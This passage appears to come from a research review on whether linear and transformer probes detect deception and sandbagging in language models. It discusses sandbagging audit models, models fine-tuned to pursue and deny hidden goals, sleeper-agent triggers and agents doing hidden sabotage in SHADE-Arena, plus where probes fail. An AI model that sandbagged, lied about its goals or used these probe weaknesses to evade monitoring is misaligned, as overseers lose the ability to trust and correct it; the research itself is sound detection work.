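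It's also possible that the probe responds to departures from expected behaviour, which for a model trained to play badly would be good moves. In earlier tests, instruction-pair probes gave correct answers higher deception scores when they broke an instruction, and something similar may happen when a model departs from its training.

Researchers could narrow down the cause of the reversal by comparing scores only on the tokens before Cedar's first bad move. The opponent always plays the same way, so many games should pass through the same positions. If the scores matched up to that point, the reversal would have to come from later in the game. Whatever the cause, the probe did not identify the games that sandbagging had spoiled, so its raised scores on Cedar may reflect a general state of the model instead of particular deceptive acts.

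### Choosing a baseline

Probe scores can't be compared directly across models, because each model has its own probe and its own typical score. The investigators therefore measured each model's scores relative to its scores on ordinary conversations. This removes any shift that fine-tuning causes equally in every score, but not a trace that appears only in some kinds of text, such as Baobab's double negatives.

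The result also depends on which conversations serve as the baseline. The investigators used a few simple exchanges, such as a greeting, a question about the capital of France, and a request for a short program. Maple's final-layer scores were higher on the tests than on these exchanges, which made the investigators more suspicious of Maple, a harmless model. When the researchers later used Alpaca, a larger and more varied collection, the difference disappeared. The probe may have been responding to something that the tests shared with Alpaca but not with the simple exchanges, such as longer or more complicated answers.

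The researchers switched to Alpaca after they knew that Maple was harmless, so the switch doesn't show that they would have chosen the right baseline in time. Cedar's scores are more convincing because they were above both baselines.

A baseline can also hide sandbagging. If a model is in the same deceptive state during ordinary conversations, subtracting those conversations' probe scores from the test scores removes the signal. An auditor needs conversations that resemble the tests but in which the model is certainly not sandbagging, and that certainty is harder to reach as the resemblance increases.

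A later result depended on this adjustment. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a feature in Cedar that an automatic description linked to the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. On the tests, this feature was more active in Cedar than in the original model only after the researchers shifted its values to make the two models match on Alpaca. Before the shift, the feature was less active on Alpaca in Cedar than in the original model.

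### Why the investigators did not trust the probes

The most informative comparisons became available only after the game, too late to help the investigators. During the game, they could see that Cedar's scores were high, but they could not check whether a password lowered them or whether the original model scored lower. An auditor examining a suspicious model in practice would usually lack a password too, and might not have a version of the model known to be harmless.

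The investigators tested the probes on held-out training data and on 53 conversations written by other AI models, of which 33 were clearly deceptive but only seven were clearly honest. They also told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's scores rose as the model's accuracy fell. This check exposed the faulty probe on Oak, but a probe that detected only the instruction to sandbag would have passed.

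The investigators were still unsure whether the probes had learned the right thing. The rules also required evidence that a referee could understand, and a raised average score explains little by itself. The investigators therefore relied on transcripts and prompting instead, and declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. The researchers think that looking more closely at which words raised the scores could have increased confidence in some of the probes, but that strong, justified confidence would have been hard to reach.

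### Probes trained directly on sandbagging

After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 8B under two system prompts of equal length, one with instructions to do well and the other with instructions to do badly without being noticed. Its accuracy was 82% under the first and 61% under the second. They kept problems that it solved under the first prompt and got wrong under the second, and used 300 samples to train a probe on each suspect model's activations.

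Another model wrote these examples, because a suspect model that was already sandbagging could have spoiled the honest ones. Any difference in a suspect model's activations as it read them therefore came from the prompt and the text, not from its own decision to underperform.

Keeping only these problems ensured that every example labelled as sandbagging had a wrong answer and every honest example had a right one. But the label then always matched both the instruction and the correctness of the answer, so the probe could have learned to detect the instruction or mathematical mistakes rather than sandbagging. Some of the mistakes may also have been ordinary ones, since the model got 18% of the problems wrong even when asked to do well. Including problems that the model got wrong under both prompts, or right under both, would have helped separate the instruction from correctness.

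The new probes were about as useful as the old ones. They gave Cedar higher scores than Llama 3.1 8B on the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe, but not on the puzzles, where Cedar was also sandbagging. Cedar's scores were again higher without the password than with it. Oak's scores were the same with and without its password, and lower than Llama 3.1 8B's even on the validation conversations.

The agreement between the two kinds of probe adds only a little to the evidence about Cedar, because researchers trained both kinds on contrasting instructions. Oak's result does not show that sandbagging leaves no internal sign. The researchers note that their training may have taught both models to underperform by reflex, without understanding that they were doing so. If so, a probe for the intention to deceive would be right not to flag Oak, even though the audit would count this as a miss.

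### Three ways to produce sandbagging

The investigators trained their probes on instructed sandbagging, but Cedar and Oak sandbagged because of fine-tuning. Whether such a probe should work depends on how similar the two kinds of sandbagging look inside a model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, using open models that answered multiple-choice questions. They produced sandbagging with a system prompt, fine-tuning that made correct answers depend on a password, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

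For each method, they computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The absolute cosine was 0.06 to 0.13 between the prompt and fine-tuning directions, and 0.17 to 0.26 between the reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning directions. Random directions gave about 0.03.

A direction computed on school science questions detected sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0, when the same method had produced the sandbagging in both. When the method changed, the average AUROC was 0.42, so the direction transferred between subjects but not between methods.

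The success across subjects is weak evidence that the detector recognises sandbagging itself, because the same kind of switch, such as the password, separates honest from sandbagging answers in both subjects. A detector that recognised only the switch would carry over equally well.

While a model was sandbagging, Le and colleagues also set its activations' component along the direction to the value it has in honest answers. This restored 96% to 104% of the lost accuracy when the direction came from the same sandbagging method, but about 0% when they used a direction from prompted sandbagging in models fine-tuned to sandbag. The directions clearly affect the answers, but a representation of the password would too, since these models answer correctly when they detect it.

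These results rule out a single dominant direction for sandbagging, but not a smaller shared component. Suppose that each direction consists of a trace of its own switch, with length 3, and a shared signal for sandbagging, with length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cosine between two such directions is then

1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

which is within the range for prompting and fine-tuning. The small overlap could also come from something else that the methods share, such as the format of the questions.

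The AUROC averaged 0.42 but ranged from 0.0 in some training runs to 1.0 in others. A score of 0.0, a complete reversal, can occur when the honest and sandbagging activations are so far apart that almost any direction separates them. Which group scores higher is then partly luck.

That possibility weakens the evidence from Cedar. Cedar is a single training run, and the same trained switch operates on all of its tests, so consistent scores across tests aren't independent confirmations. A probe unrelated to sandbagging might have given raised scores on Cedar by chance.

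Changing the training run can reverse a detector even when the method stays the same. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagging model from a harmless one fine-tuned in the same way. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on that pair, but 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 on three new pairs.

The signal does seem to move through the layers in a similar way across the methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) used the same three methods on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It proposes that early layers record along one direction whether to sandbag, and that a later layer uses this to choose the answer. Setting the component along that direction to its honest value at a single layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models. But Tan and colleagues computed a new direction for each model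 and did not test whether one would work on another, so a similar progression through the layers does not imply a shared direction.

Their set-up also shows why a detector's results might reverse between training methods. When a question has no text before it, the fine-tuned model sandbags because the password is missing, but the model trained by reinforcement learning answers honestly because nothing mentions an evaluation. A detector that responded only to extra text before the question would therefore be right on every prompt for one model and wrong on every prompt for the other.

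Researchers could use this to test a probe on both models together, with equal numbers of answers from each of the four conditions. A probe that detected only the extra text would get an AUROC of 0.5, and so would one that detected only which model it was reading. A probe that recognised the specific password would still reach 0.75, so only a score well above that would be good evidence of a shared signal.

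## The same denial from models that do and do not have the hidden goal

An assistant tells a user that it has no instructions to recommend a particular company. This is a lie if researchers trained it to steer customers towards one cloud provider, but true if they trained it to invent academic citations instead. Cooney and colleagues built seven kinds of model that pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues added an eighth, and asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. Every answer comes from a model that has learned to conceal something, so a probe can't identify the lies just by detecting that training.

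### Crossing models with questions

Suppose a probe's score depends on which model is answering (m), which goal the question is about (q), and whether the denial is a lie (g):

| Model's hidden goal | Asked about the cloud provider | Asked about invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a cloud provider | m₁ + q₁ + g | m₁ + q₂ |
| Invent citations | m₂ + q₁ | m₂ + q₂ + g |

In the cloud model, the lie scores q₁ − q₂ + g higher than the honest denial. The trace of fine-tuning, which is part of m₁, cancels because it affects both scores. In the citation model, the difference is q₂ − q₁ + g. Averaging the two differences also removes the effect of the questions, which leaves g.

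Hollinsworth and colleagues report a separate AUROC for each model, so differences between models can't affect the score, but differences between questions can. A detector that responded only to the question might do very well on one model, but it would do badly on others. For example, if it scored questions about cloud providers above questions about citations, it would rank the cloud model's answers correctly and the citation model's answers wrongly. With equal numbers of questions about each goal, its average AUROC over the eight models could be at most 0.56, or 0.5 if two of the models did not share a set of questions. The main probe averaged 0.87.

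They also compared denials of the cloud goal from the model that has it with denials from a model that doesn't, and the AUROC was 0.995. The question can't explain the separation, but a difference between the two adapters could.

The design depends on the honest denials being true. A question like "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" would not work, because every one of these models would be lying if it answered "no". Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore had another model screen all 700 questions, and removed 153 that were too general or touched on more than one goal.

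Crossing can't remove an effect that occurs only when a model answers a question about its own goal. Each model may believe it has that goal, but it has also practised denying it, and g contains the effects of both the belief and the practice.

### Checking that a model believes it has the goal

Researchers can often find out what a model believes by asking in several ways. As Smith and colleagues point out, this may not work on a model that is keeping up a lie, so researchers have to infer the belief from what the model does elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues see this as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases for lies that some method can already detect.

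To make their models, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing each hidden behaviour. Two of the prompts tell the model that the user is a woman or a man. Another tells it to make mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The rest tell it to invent citations about AI safety, promote itself, flatter researchers from Anthropic, or steer people away from harming animals. The researchers collected replies to about 2,000 questions under each prompt, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on the replies without the prompt. They produced 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen.

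These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which that reasoning showed what the model believed. For example, when asked about the user's gender, a model might write that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then tell the user that it has no such information. But the original system prompts contained instructions to reason this way, so the model could have learned both the reasoning and the denial as a script.

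A second check tests for the belief on questions that no script covers. In one, the model has to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The model that takes the user to be a woman wrote "contente", the feminine form. On questions of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender 60% of the time on average, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. Even a model that held the belief would not reach 100%, because many of the questions have good answers that don't depend on gender. The maths sandbaggers were given new maths questions, some disguised as word puzzles, and in 94% of cases they reasoned about underperforming.

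Neither check is enough on its own. The translation shows that the model uses the belief, but in a different conversation from the one where it lies. The written reasoning comes right before the lie, but may not reflect what determines the answer.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing open models trained to behave deceptively. For three families, including the models from the sandbagging audit, the builders had checked only that the behaviour occurred. For most of the others, the builders offered some evidence of belief, but a learned association between inputs and outputs could explain that evidence. The strongest evidence was for an earlier set of models with a secret about the user's gender, but even in that set, the model that was supposed to assume the user was a woman assumed a man in 23% of cases on the new tests.

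Many of the existing models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. The ordinary version, with no hidden goal, falsely confessed on four of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. On questions about four of the behaviours that Cooney and colleagues trained, it confessed to things it had never learned to do 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models. When a model's answers about itself are this unreliable, its denial may not be a lie, so a probe that fails to flag the denial may not be wrong.

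### A probe that asks "did you lie?"

Instruction-pair probes performed poorly on the 13 models, as described earlier. Cooney and colleagues also developed a probe that reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" To create its training data, they asked models which country a well-known city is in. Some prompts called for an honest answer, some for a lie that the model would admit when challenged, and some for a lie that it would keep up. An honest model and a model keeping up a lie both answer "no", so the probe has to use more than the answer to distinguish them.

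On lies told because of a system prompt, this probe had a median AUROC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81. On the fine-tuned models, these fell to 0.75 and 0.65. To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen model. The probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93, so it could detect the lie when it came from a prompt, whereas the instruction-pair probe could not.

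They conclude that fine-tuning caused the drop. It may have done so by making the denial more habitual or by changing how the model represents the lie. A poor fit between the probe and the altered weights is a less likely cause, because they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

The best detector was another language model that read the written reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues note that this score is partly an artefact, because they had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

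### Eight models and a follow-up question

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven models based on Qwen 3.6, plus their own cloud model. They ran their large dataset of knowing falsehoods through each fine-tuned model and trained a separate probe on each model's activations. Honest and dishonest examples passed through the same adapter, so the probe could not tell them apart by detecting the adapter. Their main probe, a small transformer, reads activations from six layers at every token of the last question and reply.

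Before reading the activations, they removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They again took the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" to cancel the effect of the conversation. For comparison, they calculated log p(No) − log p(Yes) from the model's probabilities for the two answers, which requires no probe or training data.

| Hidden goal or belief | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the model's yes/no probabilities | Probe recall at a 2% false-positive rate |
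|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protect animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatter Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invent citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promote itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| User is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| User is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Fail English maths questions | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The unrounded AUROCs for the first five models range from 0.904 to 0.997. The medians over all eight are 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the model's own probabilities. The model's outputs therefore contain at least some of the information the probe finds. After falsely denying its goal, a model gives "Yes, I responded truthfully" a lower probability, relative to "No", than after an honest denial.

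The two methods have similar medians but perform differently on individual models, so they may not measure the same thing. On the two gender models, the model's own probabilities were much better than the probe, so the probe missed available information. The probe was somewhat better on the models that flatter researchers and invent citations. Still, the probe may partly detect how unlikely the model was to produce the inserted "Yes". If so, it would be useful for detecting lies only as long as the model remained likely to admit them.

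Recall is also less impressive than the AUROCs. At a 2% false-positive rate, median recall was 40%, so the probe missed more than half of the lies on a typical model.

### One line in the system prompt

The cloud model allows a comparison within a single set of weights. Its system prompt ends with a line that gives the user's account tier, either enterprise or free. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the cloud model to match the reasoning and answers of a teacher, the original Qwen model with a different system prompt. The teacher's prompt included the goal of promoting the provider, Bird Labs, and an instruction to deny that goal when the user was on the enterprise tier, but it included no goal when the user was on the free tier.

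The trained model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 new questions about computer hardware from enterprise users, and on none of the same questions from free users. It told both groups that it did not have the goal. This denial is a lie when given to an enterprise user and true when given to a free user, although the weights and the question are the same.

The probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise users and 0.745 for free users. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise users, it flagged 2% of the true denials to free users. Neither a constant trace of the adapter nor the subject of the question can explain this difference.

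If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.997 means that the averages are 3.9 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.745 means that they are 0.9 apart. So about a quarter of the separation remained when the denial was true. Questions about Bird Labs may simply score higher than the others. The model may also retain some representation of the goal when it talks to free users. One of its 100 replies to free users who gave a secret password did recite the Bird Labs instructions.

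Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the tier line activates different personas, and that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. However, the word "enterprise" is also a trigger, as in a sleeper agent. It switches on a goal, a habit of concealing it, and a style of recommendation together, and the experiment doesn't separate the three. Because of the trigger, an auditor who questioned this model only as a free user would get a reassuring result from a probe that was working correctly.

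### The maths sandbagger

The probe did little better than chance on the model that fails English maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right, because the model may not believe it has the goal when someone asks about it without context. They point out that its reasoning tends to describe what it is "trained to" do, while a gender model writes that it knows the user's gender. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its AUROC on the maths model was 0.80, its lowest on any of the eight models.

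This explanation doesn't fit well with how they chose the lies. They kept a denial only if another model judged, from the written reasoning behind it, that the speaker was lying, and all 282 of the sandbagger's lies met that condition. If such reasoning doesn't show what the model believes in this case, it is weaker evidence of belief in the other seven. The sandbagger had also done best in Cooney and colleagues' tests on new tasks, although those were maths questions, not questions about the model itself.

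Hollinsworth and colleagues then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation. The model first answered a maths question wrongly and was then asked about its goal. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, and it also rose on each of the other seven models, though often only slightly. The honest denials in this test also came after another task, so the presence of an earlier task alone can't explain the increase.

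But the lies followed a reply that showed the hidden behaviour, while the honest denials followed ordinary replies. A wrong answer followed by "I don't intentionally underperform" resembles much of the probe's training data, in which the conversation itself exposes the falsehood. The earlier reply may have reminded the model of its goal, or it may have given the probe evidence that the denial was false. Researchers could test this by inserting the same wrong answer into a conversation with a model that does not sandbag. If that model's true denial also scored high, the probe would be reacting to the wrong answer.

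### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their probes as highly effective in the same setting. To find the reason, they compared their main probe with the "did you lie?" probe, on lies and on honest answers to control questions. They also tested simpler linear probes, trained on the same data as their main probe but reading one layer and one token:

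| Models | "Did you lie?" probe | Main probe | Linear probes, range over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, flattery, citations, self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| User's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median of the seven | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

The main probe's median is 0.19 higher than the "did you lie?" probe's. The best linear probe closes 0.11 of this gap and the worst closes none. So at least 0.08 of the improvement comes from reading more layers and tokens with a larger probe. The rest could come from the larger dataset or from differences in the questions, the honest examples or the versions of Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate these effects.

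For the gender models, it also matters that the main probe in this comparison read the conversation with the written reasoning still in place, because the secret appears in that reasoning in every lie. When the researchers removed the reasoning and used the follow-up question, the probe's average AUROC on the two gender models fell from 0.95 to 0.82, about the same as the "did you lie?" probe's. The change made almost no difference for the four models in the first row.

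The choice of measure makes the papers look further apart than they are. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, for which their probe's median was 0.65. A recall of 40% at a 2% false-positive rate gives

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69

for the main probe in the other paper. The thresholds are not strictly comparable, since Cooney and colleagues set theirs on ordinary chat replies and Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on each model's own honest denials. An auditor would not have labelled honest denials from a suspicious model, so the second method is the more generous one.

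### Censored answers

Hidden-goal models all depend on an adapter that researchers made for the purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that models produce without such an adapter. They asked models from Chinese developers 90 questions about politically sensitive subjects, on which such models are known to make false statements. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest.

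With the follow-up question, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. On the smallest model, with 2 billion, they had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80. No researcher had trained these models to lie for a test, so a trace of such training can't explain the results. But the developers' own training presumably taught the models to answer this way, so the lies still result from an intervention.

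The test is also easier than it sounds because the researchers left out answers that fell between the two cut-offs, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The remaining answers were flat denials of well-documented events and balanced accounts, which differ in tone as well as truthfulness. Each model's honest answers came from only two to 22 of the 90 questions, so the subject of the question could also have helped the probes. Comparing deceptive and honest answers to the same question would rule this out.

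It is also unclear what the models believe. The rating measures whether an answer contradicts independent evidence, but a model that had absorbed the official account would be wrong without lying. There is some evidence that the models know better, because the same model sometimes answers the same question truthfully and is reluctant to say "Yes" when asked if it was truthful. This reluctance alone gave AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

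### Answers changed by a hint

A cleaner test uses multiple-choice exam questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues first asked the model each question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a line saying that the answer key marked one letter as correct, which was the model's own choice in one version and a different letter in the other. They kept pairs in which the model gave the marked answer both times without mentioning the key to the user.

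For example, Qwen consistently chose C on a question about the Palaeolithic when it had no answer key. When given a key, it argued for the listed answer, which was C in one conversation and D in another. The researchers then asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and inserted "Yes" as Qwen's reply. That reply is true in the conversation where the key listed C and false in the one where it listed D.

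Both conversations contain the same question and a hint, so neither the question nor the presence of a hint can predict the label. The follow-up also avoids a difficulty that Smith and colleagues raised about prompts that change what a model believes. An answer key is good evidence, so a model might sincerely come to believe D after seeing it, but it would still be false to say that it would have chosen D without the key.

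On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the main probe and the models' own yes/no probabilities both had AUROCs close to 1. With a threshold set in advance to flag 5% of honest training examples, the main probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on the larger models and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. It flagged far more of the honest answers on the two models with the fewest active parameters.

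The two conversations still usually differ in whether the previous answer is correct. The model's consistent choice is usually right, so the lies tend to follow wrong answers. A probe that added the same amount to the scores for "Yes" and "No" after a wrong answer would not benefit, because that amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But a probe could score "Yes" as false whenever the previous answer was wrong. Researchers could check for this with questions on which the model was consistently mistaken and the key marked the right answer, so that the lie followed a correct answer.

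### A belief or a practised denial

The hint test shows that the probes can detect some falsehoods that no one trained the model to tell. It doesn't show what they detect in the hidden-goal models, because the models that believe in the goal are the same ones that have practised denying it.

Several findings are better explained by belief than by practice at denying a secret. Such practice doesn't explain why a model would choose a feminine adjective in a French translation, though that choice is evidence that the belief exists, but not that the probe detects it. The follow-up question bears more directly on the probe. If a practised denial only leaves a trace in the conversation, that trace should affect the scores for "Yes" and "No" about equally and mostly cancel out. The cancellation is only approximate because the main probe is not linear. A learned habit of denial also wouldn't readily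 explain why a model would assign a lower probability to "Yes, I responded truthfully" after a false denial.

The cloud model's training included conversations in which users of both account tiers pressed it to reveal a hidden goal, so it practised denials in both. Yet the probe flagged almost none of the denials to free users. It also missed the maths sandbagger's denial, which that model had practised too. A probe that detected practised denials should have flagged all of these. Belief explains the sandbagger's missed denial only if the sandbagger believed in its goal less firmly than the other models did, and its written reasoning shows no sign of that.

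These tests do not rule out one version of the practice explanation. The models learned from replies written under an order to conceal something, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models probably still resemble models with such an order in their prompt. A fine-tuned model might internally recreate the order when someone asks about its goal. Some of the examples used to train the probes were lies told under instruction, so the probes could respond to the recreated order. A model that represents an order to hide its goal may well also represent the fact that it has the goal, and then the two explanations are difficult to separate even in principle.

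The choice of examples also limits the conclusion. For the main results, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept lies only if a model that read the written reasoning rated them as definite lies, and kept honest denials only if it did not. Of 12,184 responses, including those to free users, 5,665 remained in the eight main comparisons. Fine-tuning affects what a model writes in its reasoning, so this filter can introduce selection bias.

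Suppose a model's reasoning states its goal in half of its false denials, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on those and 0.60 on the rest. The filtered test would give 0.95, while a test on all the false denials would give 0.775. The filter may also remove mislabelled examples, because a denial with no sign of the goal in the reasoning may not be a lie. Nobody knows how many of the excluded denials were mislabelled and how many were lies where the reasoning did not mention the goal.

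Removing the reasoning before recording the activations prevents the probe from detecting the confession itself, but the examples are still selected from occasions when the model had just written one. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who take labels from written reasoning can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only verbalised deception. The hint test is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from the model's choices with and without the misleading hint. But for the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues checked, the reasoning mentioned the hint in almost all the deceptive examples.

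A more direct test would be to train a model to deny a goal it does not have, using as many examples as the hidden-goal models received. Its denials would be practised but true. If a probe gave them low scores and still gave high scores to false denials, practice could not explain the difference. The cloud model's answers to free users come close to this test, but the original Qwen model would have given the same denials without any training, so practice had little to change. The new model would need to learn a denial it would not otherwise give, such as one with distinctive wording, and the hidden-goal models would need to use the same wording when they lie.

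## How the cases compare and which experiments separate trace from property

The six cases differ in what researchers changed, how they decided which examples were positive, and what they kept the same:

| Case | Intervention | Source of the label | Held fixed | Missing control | Reading that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | System prompt to be honest or dishonest | The prompt | Model and wording of the reply | Lies and honest replies under the same prompt | A mixture of the instruction and deceptive intent |
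| Harmful requests | Refusal training | Content of the request | Model | Answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones that are typical of their kind | Harm, with refusal mixed in at the end of the prompt |
| Sleeper agents | Backdoor training | Trigger and type of question | Model | A trigger with a harmless effect | A trained response to the trigger, harmful or not |
| Wrong answers | One adapter for each label | The adapter | Original model and training settings | A second honest and dishonest pair to test on | The adapter, with honesty unproven |
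| Sandbagging audit | Fine-tuning to underperform without a password | Accuracy with and without the password | Weights or prompt, depending on the comparison | A password with a harmless effect | In one of two sandbaggers, a state that accompanies sandbagging |
| Hidden goals | Fine-tuning to pursue a goal and deny it | Whether the model has the goal it denies | Model | Practised denials that are true | A belief that the denial is false, or a recreated order to conceal |

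Training one adapter for each label is the weakest of these designs, because the label then always matches the intervention. The hidden-goal tests are the strongest, because one fine-tuned model produces both the lies and the honest denials. The forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* raises the same worry about evaluating probes on prompted deception.

### Four combinations of intervention and property

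To measure the trace and the property separately, researchers need examples with both, with neither, and with each one alone. Suppose a deception probe gives these average scores, which are invented:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0.4 |
| Intervention | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The usual comparison is between deceptive replies after an intervention and honest replies without one, and their probe scores differ by 2.4. But the intervention raises the score by 2.0 even when the model is honest, so 83% of the difference is a trace of the intervention and deception adds the other 0.4.

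If the scores in each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the usual comparison gives an AUROC of 0.955. Comparing deceptive and honest replies within either row gives 0.61. If the deceptive replies come without the intervention and the honest ones with it, the AUROC is 0.13, so the probe usually scores the honest replies higher.

The effects may not simply add. If the score with both were 3.0, deception would add 1.0 after the intervention and 0.4 without it, so no single percentage would describe the trace's contribution. The relevant figure would be the one from the row that resembles deployment.

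### Harmless controls and new training runs

A matched harmless control measures the score that the intervention produces on its own. Zolfaghari (2026) reports the experiment with separate adapters in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* and calls for such a control in every study of that design.

The control has to leave as strong a trace as the original intervention. If a weaker trace lowered the control's score from 2.0 to 1.2, researchers would attribute 1.2 points of the original model's score to deception instead of 0.4. The control must also lack the property, so a model trained to keep a harmless secret may be unsuitable because it still conceals something. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that researchers need a distribution of scores from harmless models to judge whether a score is high. Those scores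 may vary with the training method and with the length, style and language of the output.

Some traces are specific to one training run. Researchers can expose them by training a probe on several runs and testing it on entirely separate runs. Splitting the replies from one run into training and test sets does not help, because both sets carry the same trace. The strength of the test therefore depends on the number of runs, however many replies each one produces. A probe that pointed in an irrelevant direction would have a 50% chance of ranking one new pair of models correctly, but only a 3% chance (1 in 32) of ranking five independent pairs correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no estimate of error rates because it had only ten models, half of them from a practice game.

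Refitting the probe for each run can also change the results. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 system prompts in his game of allies and rivals. When he refitted the truth probe for each prompt, its AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted once, under a different prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so most of the variation came from the refitting. Studies of fine-tuned models often train a new probe for each model, which makes it hard to tell a change in the model from a change in the probe. A fixed probe can be unreliable too, because fine-tuning can rotate the representation it reads, as post-training did with the harm direction in Gemma 3.

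### Unfamiliar interventions

If all the runs share a trace, a probe can still detect it in held-out runs. To control for such a trace, researchers have to train the probe on one kind of intervention and test it on another. Cooney and colleagues did this when they took probes trained on prompted lies and tested them on models fine-tuned to lie.

When a probe trained on one intervention also works on another, this is convincing evidence that it detects the property only if the interventions really differ. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned their models on replies written under a system prompt, so the prompted and the trained lies may share a trace. A probe's failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, in which case a probe could detect one kind correctly and miss the others.

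Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a varied collection of model organisms. The invented scores illustrate why this could work. Suppose the deceptive training examples come in equal shares from K kinds of intervention, each with its own trace, and all share a signal for deception. Suppose also that the traces and the signal are all at right angles to one another. A difference-of-means probe then gives each trace 1/K of its former weight. An honest reply after one of these interventions scores 2.0/K, while deception still adds 0.4. With five kinds of intervention, the trace and deception add equally to the score, and with ten, deception adds twice as much as the trace. A trace common to all ten, such as the artificial tone of research scenarios, would keep its full weight.

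### Comparisons under the same intervention

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing only replies that received the same intervention. This does not introduce post-treatment bias, because the researchers set the intervention and nothing in the reply can change it. Sorting replies by whether the model refused can introduce that bias, because refusal is a result of training.

It is difficult to find enough lies and enough honest responses under the same instruction. In the earlier example of 1,000 instructed responses, the instruction to deceive produced 450 lies and 50 honest responses. An uninformative probe would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on these, with a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.61 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The instruction to be honest produced only 25 lies, which raises the standard error to about 0.06, so 0.61 could be chance. The 50 honest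 responses also went against the instruction to deceive, so a probe that detects disobedience could separate them from the lies.

When the intervention is fine-tuning, researchers can switch the behaviour on and off within one model, as with Cedar's password, but the switch can leave its own trace.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested AI agents in cases where the behaviour starts partway through a task without an external trigger. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, they gave every agent an ordinary task and told some to complete a hidden side task as well. Another model marked the first step in which an agent pursued the side task. Steps from that point on were positive examples. The same agents' earlier steps and all steps by agents without a side task were negative examples.

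The strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987. A probe that detected only the instruction would score an agent's earlier and later steps alike, so the earlier steps would count as false positives. But the later steps also differ in position, and by then the transcript contains the sabotage. The probe may therefore be detecting visible misconduct, which is useful, rather than an intention.

### Control tasks

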